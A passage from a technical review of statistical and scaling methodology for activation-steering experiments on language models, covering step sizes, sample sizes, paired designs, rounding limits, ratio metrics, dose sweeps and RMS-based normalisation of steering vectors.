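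For steering, the best step for estimating the slope can be large. Suppose the behaviour has a base rate of 50% and steering shifts its log-odds in proportion to $s$. With 100 answers per side, the formula gives a best step that shifts the log-odds by about 1.06, which raises the rate to 74%. With 10,000 answers per side, the best step still raises it to 62%, and the typical error in the slope falls from about 16% to 3.5%. These figures assume that the response is smooth between zero and $s$. If an activation plateau ends in between, the estimate mixes the slope on the plateau with the jump at its edge.

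Nobody knows $B$ and $\sigma^2$ in advance. Because the best step changes so slowly with $n$, its constant factor matters a lot. Li, Lam and Peng (2026), in *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration*, show that a small pilot run is enough to set this constant. Asymptotically, their two-stage method has the same leading error as one that uses the best step from the start, and the pilot takes a negligible share of the samples. Rough estimates suffice because the step depends on $B$ and $\sigma^2$ through a sixth root, so getting $B$ wrong by a factor of two changes the step by only about 26%.

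There is also a way to avoid the step altogether. Zazanis and Suri (1993), in *Convergence Rates of Finite-Difference Sensitivity Estimates for Stochastic Systems*, found that direct gradient methods converge faster than the best finite difference wherever they apply. One of them, the likelihood ratio method, applies to language models, because a researcher with access to the model can differentiate the probability of any text it produced:

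$$f'(0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \cdot \frac{d}{ds}\log p_s(\text{text})\Big|_{s=0}\right].$$

The estimate has no finite-difference bias, but it has high variance. Every token in the answer adds a term to the derivative, and most of those terms are unrelated to the behaviour.

### How many samples a small shift takes

A researcher who only wants to know whether steering had any effect faces a similar cost. For a yes-or-no outcome with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the two arms, the usual approximation is

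$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers per arm. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Near a base rate of 50% this gives:

| Shift between the arms | Answers per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 390 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,570 |
| 1 percentage point | 39,000 |

As long as the effect is proportional to the intervention's size, an intervention a tenth as large has a tenth of the effect, and detecting it takes a hundred times as many answers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, or 384 per coefficient, so a comparison between two of their coefficients could reliably detect a shift of about 10 percentage points on those prompts. The sample size is closer to 12 for judging whether the result carries over to other prompts.

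Effects on rare behaviours are even harder to measure. An intervention that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a behaviour raises a 50% rate to 60%, and detecting that change takes about 400 answers per arm. The same increase in log-odds raises a 1% rate to only 1.5%, which takes about 8,200 answers per arm to detect.

Discrete outcomes, such as whether a model's answer changes, miss smaller effects. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models, then changed these features one at a time. Of about 41,000 interventions on the question or the answer options, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one. Those 35 came from only 14 combinations of a feature and a prompt, because they tested five versions of the intervention on each combination.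 Interventions on random features corrected 8 answers in about 28,500 attempts. The logit margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one can be measured for every intervention, including the great majority that don't change the chosen answer.

### Paired runs without sampling

The difficulty mostly disappears when a researcher reads logits directly and runs the same prompts with and without the change. Nothing in the two runs is random, so the change on prompt $i$ is

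$$\Delta_i \approx s\,g_i,$$

with $g_i$ the slope for that prompt. The average effect is $s$ times the average slope, and its spread across prompts is $s$ times the spread of the slopes. Halving $s$ halves both, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

Suppose that the logit difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, and that a small push raises it by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A paired design, which runs each prompt with and without the push, needs a little over 30 prompts to detect the effect with 80% power. If the steered and unsteered groups use different prompts, the variation between prompts no longer cancels, and the experiment needs about 14,000 prompts per group. If halving the push halves both the average effect and its standard deviation, the paired design still needs a little over 30 prompts, while the unpaired one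 needs about 57,000 per group.

Sampled text can get part of this benefit if both runs use the same random numbers to choose tokens (called common random numbers in the simulation literature). The runs then produce identical text until the push changes a token choice. For a short answer and a small push, the chance of such a change is roughly proportional to $s$, and so is the variance of the difference in outcomes. *Enhanced Balancing of Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Stochastic Estimation* (2019) gives a general rule that the best step shrinks as $n^{-1/(2(q_1+q_2))}$ when the bias grows as $s^{q_1}$ and the variance grows as $1/(ns^{2q_2})$. Shared random numbers lower $q_2$ from 1 to ½, so the two-sided step can shrink as $n^{-1/5}$. In a long answer, though, the two texts will almost certainly diverge, after which they are nearly as different as two independent samples and most of the advantage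 is lost.

Even with paired logits, rounding limits how small an effect can be measured. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three significant digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a shift of 0.05 in a logit of 20 is lost when the logit is stored in this format. Rounding also affects the displacement itself. Adding a unit vector to an activation of length 300 changes a typical entry by about 0.3%, which is close to the largest rounding error in bfloat16, so many entries would round back to their old values.

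If the outcome has rounding errors of size $\varepsilon$, a two-sided slope estimate with step size $s$ is off by up to roughly $|B|s^2 + \varepsilon/s$, where $B$ is the cubic coefficient in the outcome's Taylor expansion. The step that minimizes this error is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. Switching all computation from bfloat16 to 32-bit arithmetic makes $\varepsilon$ about 65,000 times smaller and the best step about 40 times smaller. As a push shrinks, rounding error hides the change in KL divergence sooner than the change in a logit difference, because halving a small push quarters the divergence but only roughly halves the change in the logit difference. On a plateau, where the slope is low, rounding error can hide the change in either measure even at a dose that looks moderate.

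### Ratios with small denominators

Researchers often divide an effect by a baseline so that they can compare prompts. This can wreck an average. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, take pairs of sentences that differ in meaning, such as a question about battery storage and the same question about capacitor storage. They split the difference between the two activations into a few learned directions, remove some of these from one activation, and measure how far the model's prediction moves towards its prediction for the other sentence:

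$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{target}}\,\|\,p_{\text{after}})}{D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{target}}\,\|\,p_{\text{before}})}.$$

$R = 1$ means that the intervention reproduced the target exactly, and $R = 0$ means that it came no closer to the target. Pairs whose predictions were almost identical to begin with can distort the average. Suppose 99 pairs each have $R = 0.1$, and in the remaining pair the divergence rises from 0.001 to 0.05. This change is negligible in absolute terms, but it gives $R = -49$ and lowers the average over all 100 pairs to −0.39.

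Something like this happened with Falcon3-7B, where the median was 0.169 but the plain mean was negative. Ahtesham and Zhong excluded pairs whose baseline divergence fell outside the 5th to 95th percentile, and reported medians and winsorised means, which replace each outlier with a less extreme value. Filtering on the baseline is safer than filtering on $R$ because researchers can do it before seeing any results. A median describes the typical pair, so it could stay at zero even if the intervention had a real effect on a tenth of the pairs. Researchers can also average the divergences before and after the intervention separately and divide once at the end, which gives nearly identical pairs almost no weight.

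The rescaled logit difference in activation patching has the same weakness, because its denominator is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

### Comparing interventions of unequal size

A learned direction can appear to beat a random one just because it got a bigger push. Matching the lengths in advance is the cleanest solution. Nourbakhsh and colleagues didn't match them, so they adjusted for size afterwards with a regression. Their outcome was the absolute change in the logit margin, and they compared the features they had selected with randomly chosen active ones:

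| Where they intervened | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.023 | 0.008 (−0.001 to 0.017) |
| Answer options | 0.058 | 0.049 (0.014 to 0.084) |
| Both together | 0.041 | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.048) |

The advantage on the answer options remains, but the pooled advantage is no longer distinguishable from zero. By the regression's measure of edit size, the selected features received smaller edits than the random ones (medians of 11.5 and 14.2), so larger edits are unlikely to have inflated the pooled advantage. The drop may instead come from one of the regression's other controls, which included how often a feature is active, the initial margin and the dataset.

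The size measure is also flawed because it expresses a feature's change in units of that feature's standard deviation but ignores the length of the direction that the feature multiplies. Like a steering coefficient on its own, it doesn't determine the length of the displacement. That length is easy to compute, and a regression on it would be more convincing.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also raised features by one, two and four standard deviations. Going from one to four increased the average absolute change for selected features only from 0.164 to 0.268, and the change grew at both steps in just 51.8% of combinations of feature and prompt. Three values in random order would increase at both steps a sixth of the time, so larger interventions do tend to have larger effects, but the effects are far from proportional to the size of the intervention. This may be partly because the average uses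 absolute values. Noise in either direction counts as a positive change, which keeps the average above zero even for a feature with no effect.

### Checking results while the experiment runs

Continuing to sample until a small effect becomes significant raises the false positive rate. A researcher who tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first $p < 0.05$ will get a false positive about 14% of the time when there is no real effect.

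Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a remedy from sequential statistics to interventions on networks. The researcher first fixes what the average is over: a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. A confidence sequence then gives an interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true mean. The researcher can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. In the simplest version, run $n$ gets an error allowance of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, with $\delta = 0.05$ here standing for the total allowance, and the interval's half-width is

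$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

After 2,000 runs, the interval that allows checking the results at any time has a half-width of 0.070, more than double the 0.030 of the corresponding interval for a sample size fixed in advance.

A second way to construct the interval often makes it much narrower. For each candidate value $m$ of the true mean, a hypothetical gambler bets at fair odds on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The interval therefore excludes every $m$ for which the stake has grown that much. Asiaee tried both versions on GPT-2 Small, patching 13 attention heads in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. The patches recovered about 97% of the clean logit difference. The betting version needed 102 runs to establish that recovery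 was at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simple version.

That saving depends on low variance, and nearly all the scores in this task were presumably close to 1. A yes-or-no outcome near 50% has the highest variance possible for a score between 0 and 1, so betting saves much less when small steering effects need the most samples to measure. Pairing also helps here. Asiaee recommends testing two candidates on the same inputs and tracking the difference, which usually varies less than either score. In one such comparison of two ways to simplify a digit-recognition network, the estimated difference was 0.033. The simple method gave a margin of 0.067 and betting gave 0.016, so only betting could distinguish the two.

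Logit differences are unbounded, but the simplest versions of these guarantees require bounded scores, so Asiaee clips the recovery score to between 0 and 1. This is mostly harmless for large effects but biases small ones upward. If an intervention has no effect on average and its measured recovery varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, replacing the negative values with zero raises the average to about 0.02. Clipping to between −1 and 1 avoids this bias.

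Whether the choice of outcome measure matters can also depend on how severe the intervention is. Asiaee replaced the values of randomly chosen hidden units with their values on another input and checked how well a simplified network still matched the original. At swap probabilities of 20% or less, three measures of agreement gave overlapping intervals. At 50% the measures diverged, with a score of 0.674 by matching predictions and 0.578 by a clipped KL divergence.

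### No effect, or too small a dose?

A null result can mean that the direction doesn't matter to the output or that the intervention was too small to show that it does. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports many null results with this ambiguity, from six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each tested at eight points in its training. At every size, a linear probe (a classifier that reads a variable off the activation along a single direction) worked almost perfectly from training step 1,000 onwards. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation, with length 1. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the change in the answer score was within the range typical of random directions of the same length. In four of the other five, the score moved the wrong way. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 outside that range. Xun concludes that information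 becomes readable in a network well before it can be used to change the network's behaviour.

The objection that the intervention was too small has some merit. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 over training. A push of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical component at the start of training and less than half of it at the end, so using the same nominal strength throughout amounted to running very different experiments.

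Xun replies that in the null cases the dose-response curves were flat at every strength tested, and that the random controls had matching lengths. But the paper doesn't list the strengths, and a plateau would produce a flat curve over a narrow range. The matched controls show that the probe direction was no better than a random one at the same dose, but that will be true of every direction if the dose is too small for anything to work.

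The effects of small interventions can also be too small to distinguish from noise. The largest effect of a unit push anywhere in the study was 0.016 in logit units. Xun counts an effect as unresolved if it is below the noise floor, which is the median absolute effect of the random pushes. That floor was 0.029 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 for the 12-billion-parameter model, so no unit push had a resolved effect in either model.

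The measurements still give a rough bound. At the end of training, the measured effect in the largest model was about 0.002. If the response is linear, a push as large as the natural component would have an effect of only about 0.005. Even if the true effect of a unit push were as large as the noise floor, the scaled-up effect would be only about 0.07. So this direction may well have little influence for small pushes, but that conclusion depends on a linear extrapolation, which plateaus make unreliable. Staying within two standard deviations of the random controls is also weak evidence of no effect, because a noisy measurement can easily fall within that range even when there is an effect. A stronger claim would need a confidence interval that excludes any effect large enough to matter.

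A sweep over doses can settle much of this if it goes far enough. It should continue at least until random directions of the same length visibly disturb the output, since all the smaller doses may lie on a plateau where the output barely changes. If the chosen direction still has no more effect than the random ones at that point, the null result is fairly convincing for that layer and those prompts. If it has a larger effect than they do at some intermediate dose, the smaller doses were too small. If it has an effect only where random directions have the same one, the intervention is probably just damaging the model, which capability budgets are meant to limit.

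Ahtesham and Zhong's sweep gave a positive result. As they removed 1, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 of the learned directions from DeepSeek-MoE-16B's activations, the median of $R$ rose from 0.031 to 0.290. Controls of the same length, built from directions that the sentence pair didn't involve, stayed between 0.000 and 0.002 in size. But each step increased both the number of directions removed and the length of the change, so the sweep doesn't show how the response to a single direction grows with dose.

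## Unit directions and scaling by RMS activation

A dose sweep is easier to interpret if the direction stays fixed and only the length of the displacement changes. Researchers usually arrange this by dividing the steering vector by its own length, so that it no longer carries any size, and then multiplying it by a number tied to the activations at that layer. One common version uses the RMS activation:

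$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\text{RMS}(h)\,\hat v, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\|v\|_2}.$$

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, used this formula on questions that come with two contradictory documents, for example one that dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and another that dates it to 1985. For a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, they took the difference of means between answers that followed one document and answers that followed the other, and scaled it to length 1. Without steering, 51.5% of the answers followed the second document. Adding the direction with $\alpha = 3$ raised this share to 74.7%, and $\alpha = -3$ lowered it to 32.2%. A random direction of the same length left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

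### Reasons to separate direction from size

A difference-of-means vector can be longer for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, such as a difference in topic or format between the two groups of examples, and this distorts comparisons between vectors. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports the flipping dose, the lowest dose at which a prompt's answer switches between refusal and compliance, for several difference-of-means vectors in Tülu-3-8B with raw lengths from 2.8 to 5.9. When all vectors had the same length, the flipping dose varied little between them. In multiples of the raw vectors, the median flipping dose on a set of harmful requests ranged from 0.82 to 2.46, and most of that threefold spread came from the vectors' lengths. Comparing raw coefficients would have made the longer vectors seem more efficient.

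Activation lengths also change with depth. If a block's update has $a$ times the RMS of the stream and makes an angle $\theta$ with it, then, as *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) derives,

$$\text{RMS}(h_{\text{next}})^2 = \text{RMS}(h)^2\,(1 + a^2 + 2a\cos\theta).$$

Suppose every update has 0.3 times the RMS of the stream and is perpendicular to it. The RMS then grows by about 4% per update and is 16 times larger after the 64 updates of a 32-block model. If the cosine between each update and the stream is 0.1 instead of zero, the RMS becomes 88 times larger. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that updates tend to lengthen the stream unless they systematically oppose it. Early in training, when the updates point in roughly the same direction as the initial embedding, the length can grow about linearly with the number of layers.

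This growth depends on the architecture. If all updates are perpendicular and have the same RMS, $c$, the stream's RMS after $n$ updates is $c\sqrt{n}$. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cancels this growth by dividing the accumulated stream by $\sqrt{n}$, so its RMS stays near $c$. An intervention with a fixed coefficient would therefore have roughly the same size relative to the stream at every depth of such a model, but not in most others.

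Absolute activation lengths can differ even between versions of one model. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, steers a Qwen model with unit vectors and a coefficient of 60. The model's weights are compressed to four bits each, and its activations at layer 10 have a mean length of about 430, so the dose is 0.14. The paper gives a mean length of about 50 without compression, where a coefficient of 7 would have the same dose. It attributes the difference to compression, but that effect would be surprisingly large, because compressed weights are supposed to approximate the originals. Averaging over different tokens could also contribute.

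RMSNorm provides another reason. Putting the steered activation into its formula gives

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h+\delta) = g \odot \left(\frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)} + \alpha\hat v\right)\cdot\frac{\text{RMS}(h)}{\text{RMS}(h+\delta)}.$$

The last factor is close to 1 for small doses, so at every layer and for every token, $\alpha$ is approximately the length of the change in the vector that the next block reads, before the gains $g$ rescale its entries. The displacement stays in the stream, but its dose shrinks as the stream grows. If the stream triples in length by the last block, a dose of 0.2 falls to about 0.067 there, apart from any changes the displacement caused on the way.

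### One RMS as an ordinary amount of variation

Under an idealised assumption, an $\alpha$ of 1 also has a statistical meaning. Suppose that the activations at a layer have mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, with no correlations. (Statisticians call such a distribution centred and isotropic.) Each entry then has variance $\sigma^2$, so for large $d$ the RMS activation is very close to $\sigma$. The projection onto any unit vector $u$ has variance

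$$\text{Var}(h\cdot u) = u^\top(\sigma^2 I)\,u = \sigma^2.$$

The standard deviation of the activation's component along any unit direction $\hat v$ is therefore one RMS. Adding one RMS along $\hat v$ moves the activation by one standard deviation in that direction, and ordinary inputs often differ by that much.

A weaker version holds for any activation. The squared projections of $h$ onto any $d$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors add up to $\|h\|_2^2 = d\cdot\text{RMS}(h)^2$, so their average is $\text{RMS}(h)^2$. One RMS is thus a typical size for the projection of $h$ onto a direction chosen at random. The isotropic assumption extends this to a direction that a researcher chose for its connection with a behaviour.

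### Converting between RMS and relative dose

Because an activation's L2 norm is $\sqrt{d}$ times its RMS, the recipe gives much smaller displacements than its description might suggest. A push of $\alpha$ RMS has a relative dose of

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a displacement perpendicular to the activation, the dose also fixes how far the activation turns and how much longer it gets. With $d = 4096$ and an RMS activation of 0.5, which makes the L2 norm 32, the values are:

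| Displacement in RMS | Length | Relative dose $\eta$ | Turn | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.9° | 0.01% |
| 12.8 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 11° | 2% |
| 64 | 32 | 1 | 45° | 41% |

The dose of 0.2 that Raj used to compare depths is therefore nearly 13 RMS in a model of this width. If activations were isotropic, a projection that large would be very unusual. Yet the same displacement changes the activation's length by only 2%, so how large it seems depends on whether we compare it with the variation along a single direction or with the whole vector.

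Assefa and Cho's pushes of 3 RMS would be a dose of about 0.09 if $d$ is near 1,000, as is usual for a model of that size. They needed larger pushes to get the model to mention that its documents disagreed. On 109 prompts where an explicit instruction to mention the disagreement had failed, a second direction succeeded 20 times at 6 RMS and 29 times at 8 RMS.

Width also matters when a setting is reused in another model. Going from $d = 1024$ to $d = 4096$ with the same $\alpha$ halves the relative dose, so $\alpha$ must double to keep that dose the same. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed preserves the size of the push relative to the activation's projection onto a random direction, while keeping the relative dose fixed preserves the angle. The formula doesn't determine which choice better preserves the effect on behaviour.

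Steering vectors added at several layers accumulate in the residual stream. Adding one RMS along the same direction at each of 16 consecutive layers gives a total of about 16 RMS if the stream doesn't grow in between. For $d = 4096$, the total dose is 0.25, although the dose at each layer is only 0.016.

### Which length to use

Scaling by each activation's RMS is one of several conventions. They differ in how long the displacement is when the coefficient is 1, and so in what stays constant when a researcher changes the behaviour, the token or the layer:

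| Displacement length at $\alpha = 1$ | What stays constant |
|---|---|
| length of the raw difference vector | size relative to the contrast between the two groups |
| average raw length over several behaviours | length across behaviours at one layer |
| mean activation length at the layer | length across tokens, and average dose across layers |
| RMS or L2 norm of the activation being changed | dose for every token |

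*Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps its vectors at their raw length, so that the data determine what a coefficient of 1 means. But when it compares methods of extracting vectors, it rescales the vectors to a common length, so that a larger intervention isn't mistaken for a better direction. This seems sensible, because raw length is useful for questions such as "what happens at twice the natural contrast?" but is a poor basis for ranking directions.

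Raj takes an intermediate approach. At each layer, Raj averages the lengths of the vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and rescales every vector to that average:

$$\tilde v_b = \frac{m_\ell}{\|v_b\|_2}\,v_b,$$

where $m_\ell$ is the average length at layer $\ell$ and $v_b$ is the vector for behaviour $b$. The coefficient is now comparable across behaviours within a layer, but not across layers, so Raj also reports the relative dose. Equalising the lengths has a cost. If the natural contrast for one behaviour really is twice as large as for another, the same $\alpha$ is a different fraction of each.

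One can also choose any coefficient and then calculate the size of the change relative to the activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this when comparing two methods for steering between languages. Its largest relative changes tended to occur in later layers, whereas a fixed unit vector would produce smaller relative changes there if activations grow with depth. Raw difference vectors can produce this pattern if they grow faster with depth than the activations do. So we can't assume that a fixed coefficient produces smaller relative changes in later layers unless the vector's length is also fixed.

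Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, scale by the mean activation length over their negative examples. Even with this scaling, they choose separate weak, intermediate and strong multipliers for each combination of model and layer.

A similar-sounding rule gives a different result. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) rescales vectors to the norm of the mean activation, which is never more than the mean norm and can be a good deal less. If $\mu$ is the mean activation and $V$ is the total variance over all $d$ entries,

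$$\|\mu\|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|h\|_2^2 - V.$$

When variation around the mean accounts for half the average squared length of the activations, the norm of the mean is only about 0.71 times the root-mean-square length. For centred activations, the norm of the mean is zero, so scaling a unit steering direction by it would produce no steering.

A push can be scaled to the layer's mean activation length or to each token's own length, depending on what it should resemble. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* notes that a layer reads only normalised activations, so it can't adjust its update to a token's length. It can match the stream's length only on average, and its updates are too small or too large for tokens with unusual activations. A push scaled to the layer's mean is more like one of the network's own updates in this respect. Scaling to each token's length changes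 the next block's input by about the same amount at every token, which is closer to what most people mean by a constant dose.

### Which tokens the average covers

A mean activation length also depends on the tokens in the average. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered three models with features from sparse autoencoders. They scaled each feature's direction to length 1 and chose the range of coefficients from the mean activation length at the steered layer:

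| Model | Mean activation length | Largest coefficient | Relative dose | Displacement in RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 0.52 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 | 0.29 | 18 |

A coefficient of 10 is a substantial intervention in the Llama model but gives a dose of 0.006 in the Qwen model. The means in the table cover every token of six prompts, including the special tokens that mark the start of a turn. On the text that Qwen generates, the mean activation length is only about 840, so a coefficient of 1,000 gives a dose of 1.19, nearly twice the dose on the prompts.

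The measured increase in activation length fits the higher dose. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 should make an activation of length 1,577 about 1.18 times as long, and one of length 840 about 1.56 times as long. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average of 1.57 and attribute the difference from 1.18 to the shorter activations on generated text. But they also report averaging this ratio over prompt positions only, in which case the generated text can't explain the difference.

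A single very long activation could explain the mean of 1,577. If a prompt has 20 tokens, of which 19 have activations of length 840 and one has an activation of length 15,600, the mean is 1,578, and the push would still lengthen 19 of the 20 activations by a factor of 1.56. This explanation is plausible because the first token in many transformers has a far longer activation than the rest, but it is still a guess. If it is right, the mean is well above the activation length of almost every token.

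The published lengths for Gemma-2-2B may have a similar problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a mean of 772 at layer 20, while Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, report about 75 at layer 22. Two more layers are very unlikely to shorten the residual stream vector tenfold, so the two groups probably measured different things.

Padding can also affect the mean. To process prompts of different lengths together, software pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) takes its steering direction from the last real token of each prompt but averages activation norms over all positions, including padding. Adding one long prompt to a batch could therefore change the size of the intervention even if the coefficient stays the same. Averaging only over the steered positions avoids this problem, and a median is safer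 than a mean if a few of those activations have very large norms.

### A fixed set of coefficients at different depths

Khan and colleagues wanted to predict which sparse-autoencoder features are easy to steer. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points, testing the same coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer. In Gemma-2-9B, 3% of the features never reached this threshold at layer 20, compared with 46% at layer 36. Activations that grow with depth would produce roughly this pattern, since a fixed coefficient makes a smaller relative change to a larger activation.

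The result for the smaller Gemma-2-2B is harder to explain. At layer 24, near the end of the network, steering made so many outputs incoherent that Khan and colleagues excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute the incoherence to the activation length, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, so that the fixed coefficients steered 2.5 times as strongly.

That explanation gets the effect of length backwards. Their formula adds $\alpha v$, which doesn't depend on the activation, so the relative dose is 2.5 times smaller when the activation is 2.5 times longer. If their code did multiply the coefficient by the activation length, the displacement would be 2.5 times longer, but the relative dose would be the same at both layers. The growth in length doesn't increase the relative dose in either case, so something else must cause the incoherence. A push so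 close to the end of the network may affect the logits almost directly, because hardly any blocks are left to compensate for it.

### When one RMS is not ordinary

Real activations are not centred or isotropic, and a few entries can be much larger than the others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions such outliers and growth in length as problems of the residual stream in large models.

Suppose that 4,095 of an activation's 4,096 entries have size 0.5 and the remaining one has size 100. The RMS is then 1.64, whereas it would be 0.5 without the outlier. Along a direction that doesn't involve the outlier, a push of one RMS is about three times the expected variation. But the next block divides every entry by 1.64, so the push still changes the block's input by a length of about 1, as it would without the outlier. The RMS is therefore still the right unit for measuring changes in the block's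 input, but it overestimates ordinary variation.

A large mean has a similar effect. If the mean activation accounts for three quarters of the average squared length, variation accounts for only a quarter, and the typical standard deviation along a direction is half the RMS. Subtracting the mean before computing the RMS corrects for this, but the result differs from the RMS used in RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

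Uneven variation across directions matters more, because no single scaling factor can correct for it. For example, if centred activations have $d = 4096$ and one direction carries 20% of the total variance, the standard deviation along that direction is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 4096} \approx 29$ RMS, while the other directions average about 0.9 RMS. A push of one RMS would then be about 1/29 of a standard deviation along the first direction, but about one standard deviation along most of the others.

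Activations may well vary unusually widely in the directions people use for steering. In Kazei's plots of late-layer activations in Qwen3-1.7B, the activations that precede wrong answers form a cloud elongated roughly along the difference between the means for refusals and wrong answers. Some methods account for this because they scale by the standard deviation along the chosen direction instead of by the RMS.

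### Equal length, unequal effect

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether displacements of equal length do equal damage by steering Qwen3-1.7B against three features at once. The sum of three unit vectors has a length of

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(c_{12} + c_{13} + c_{23})},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between two of them. Here the cosines were −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, which gives 1.91. A coefficient of −500 on the sum therefore produced a displacement of length 955, close to that of a single unit vector with a coefficient of −1,000. Someone who compared the two interventions at the same coefficient would have given the sum almost twice the dose.

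At these matched sizes, the joint push and random pushes turned the activations by the same average angle and lengthened them by similar factors, 1.50 and 1.58 respectively. The joint push filled 7 of 72 answers with meaningless codes, for example in place of the ingredients in a soup recipe, while random pushes did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers. But the random pushes reduced the variety of the vocabulary to about two thirds of its normal level, so the two differed partly in the kind of damage they did. The contrast was greater in Gemma-2-2B, where a joint push made 58% of the answers to everyday requests degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same length.

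Very long injected vectors can also have effects specific to their direction. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report which position in a prompt received an injected concept vector. The injected vectors are three to six times as long as the activations they change, at layers 0 to 3, before the residual stream has grown much. Random vectors of the same length at each position did not reproduce the effect in 180,000 trials per model.

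The effect of a given dose also depends on the depth at which it is applied. Raj steered with the vector for one behaviour at a fixed dose of 0.20 and measured how much the other behaviours changed. The average change in the probability of the behaviour-matching answer was about 0.036 at 42% of the models' depth, but 0.006 to 0.016 at the other six depths. Khan and colleagues found variation within a single layer, layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, where the features that reached the refusal threshold needed coefficients from 2 to 10. Features whose directions lay close to many others in the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients, perhaps because pushing along one of them also activates its neighbours.

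### The geometry that normalisation assumes

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, raise the more basic objection that dividing a difference of means $v$ by $\|v\|_2$ requires a notion of length, and that people usually choose the Euclidean one without arguing for it. The difference of means itself doesn't require a notion of length. If we change the coordinates of the activations by applying an invertible matrix $A$, the difference vector becomes $Av$ and still connects the two group means.

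Two steering vectors might each have length 1, with one along the first coordinate and the other along the second. If the first coordinate were measured in units a tenth the size, its values would be ten times larger, and the first vector would have length 10. Normalising in the new units would make the first intervention a tenth as large and leave the second unchanged. The activations contain the same information in either set of units, but "equal dose" refers to a different pair of interventions in each. Although Yao and colleagues don't consider normalisation invalid, they want researchers to state which changes of description their conclusions should hold under.

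For the residual stream, the architecture partly justifies the Euclidean choice. If the initial embeddings and everything the blocks write to the stream are multiplied by 10, RMSNorm cancels the factor, so the model gives the same answers, but the stream's activations are ten times longer. A unit vector with a fixed coefficient is then a tenth as large relative to the activations, while $\alpha\,\text{RMS}(h)\,\hat v$ grows with the stream and has the same effect as before. Its effect also stays the same if the stream is rotated and the weights are adjusted to match, provided the gains in RMSNorm are moved into the weights that follow them. Stretching a single coordinate, however, changes the number that RMSNorm divides by, and in general no adjustment of the other weights can undo that.

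Euclidean length therefore affects how a block processes the residual stream. This supports using it to measure an intervention's size relative to the activation, although interventions of equal length can have different effects.

The justification is weaker inside an attention head, which compares a query vector and a key vector through their dot product. In the basic form of attention, stretching the space of queries in almost any way and applying the inverse change to the keys leaves every dot product the same. This can change the lengths of the keys and the angles between them without affecting what the model computes, so "one RMS" of a key vector has no comparable meaning.

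Yao and colleagues also warn against treating a probe's weights as a steering direction. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, but they change differently when a coordinate is rescaled. If the first coordinate becomes ten times larger, the first entry of a steering direction is multiplied by ten, whereas the probe's first weight must be divided by ten to give the same reading. Scaling the probe's weights to length 1 and adding them to the activation assumes that the direction used to read a variable is also the right one for changing it. Kazei found an angle of 63° between the probe direction and the difference of means for the same distinction. Xun's null results came from adding probe directions of length 1, so they could be due to the choice of direction as well as the small dose.

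## Measuring distance by how activations vary

A multiple of the RMS activation is the same length in every direction, but activations don't vary equally in every direction. To take this into account, a researcher can run the model on ordinary text, collect $N$ activations at one layer, and compute their mean and covariance:

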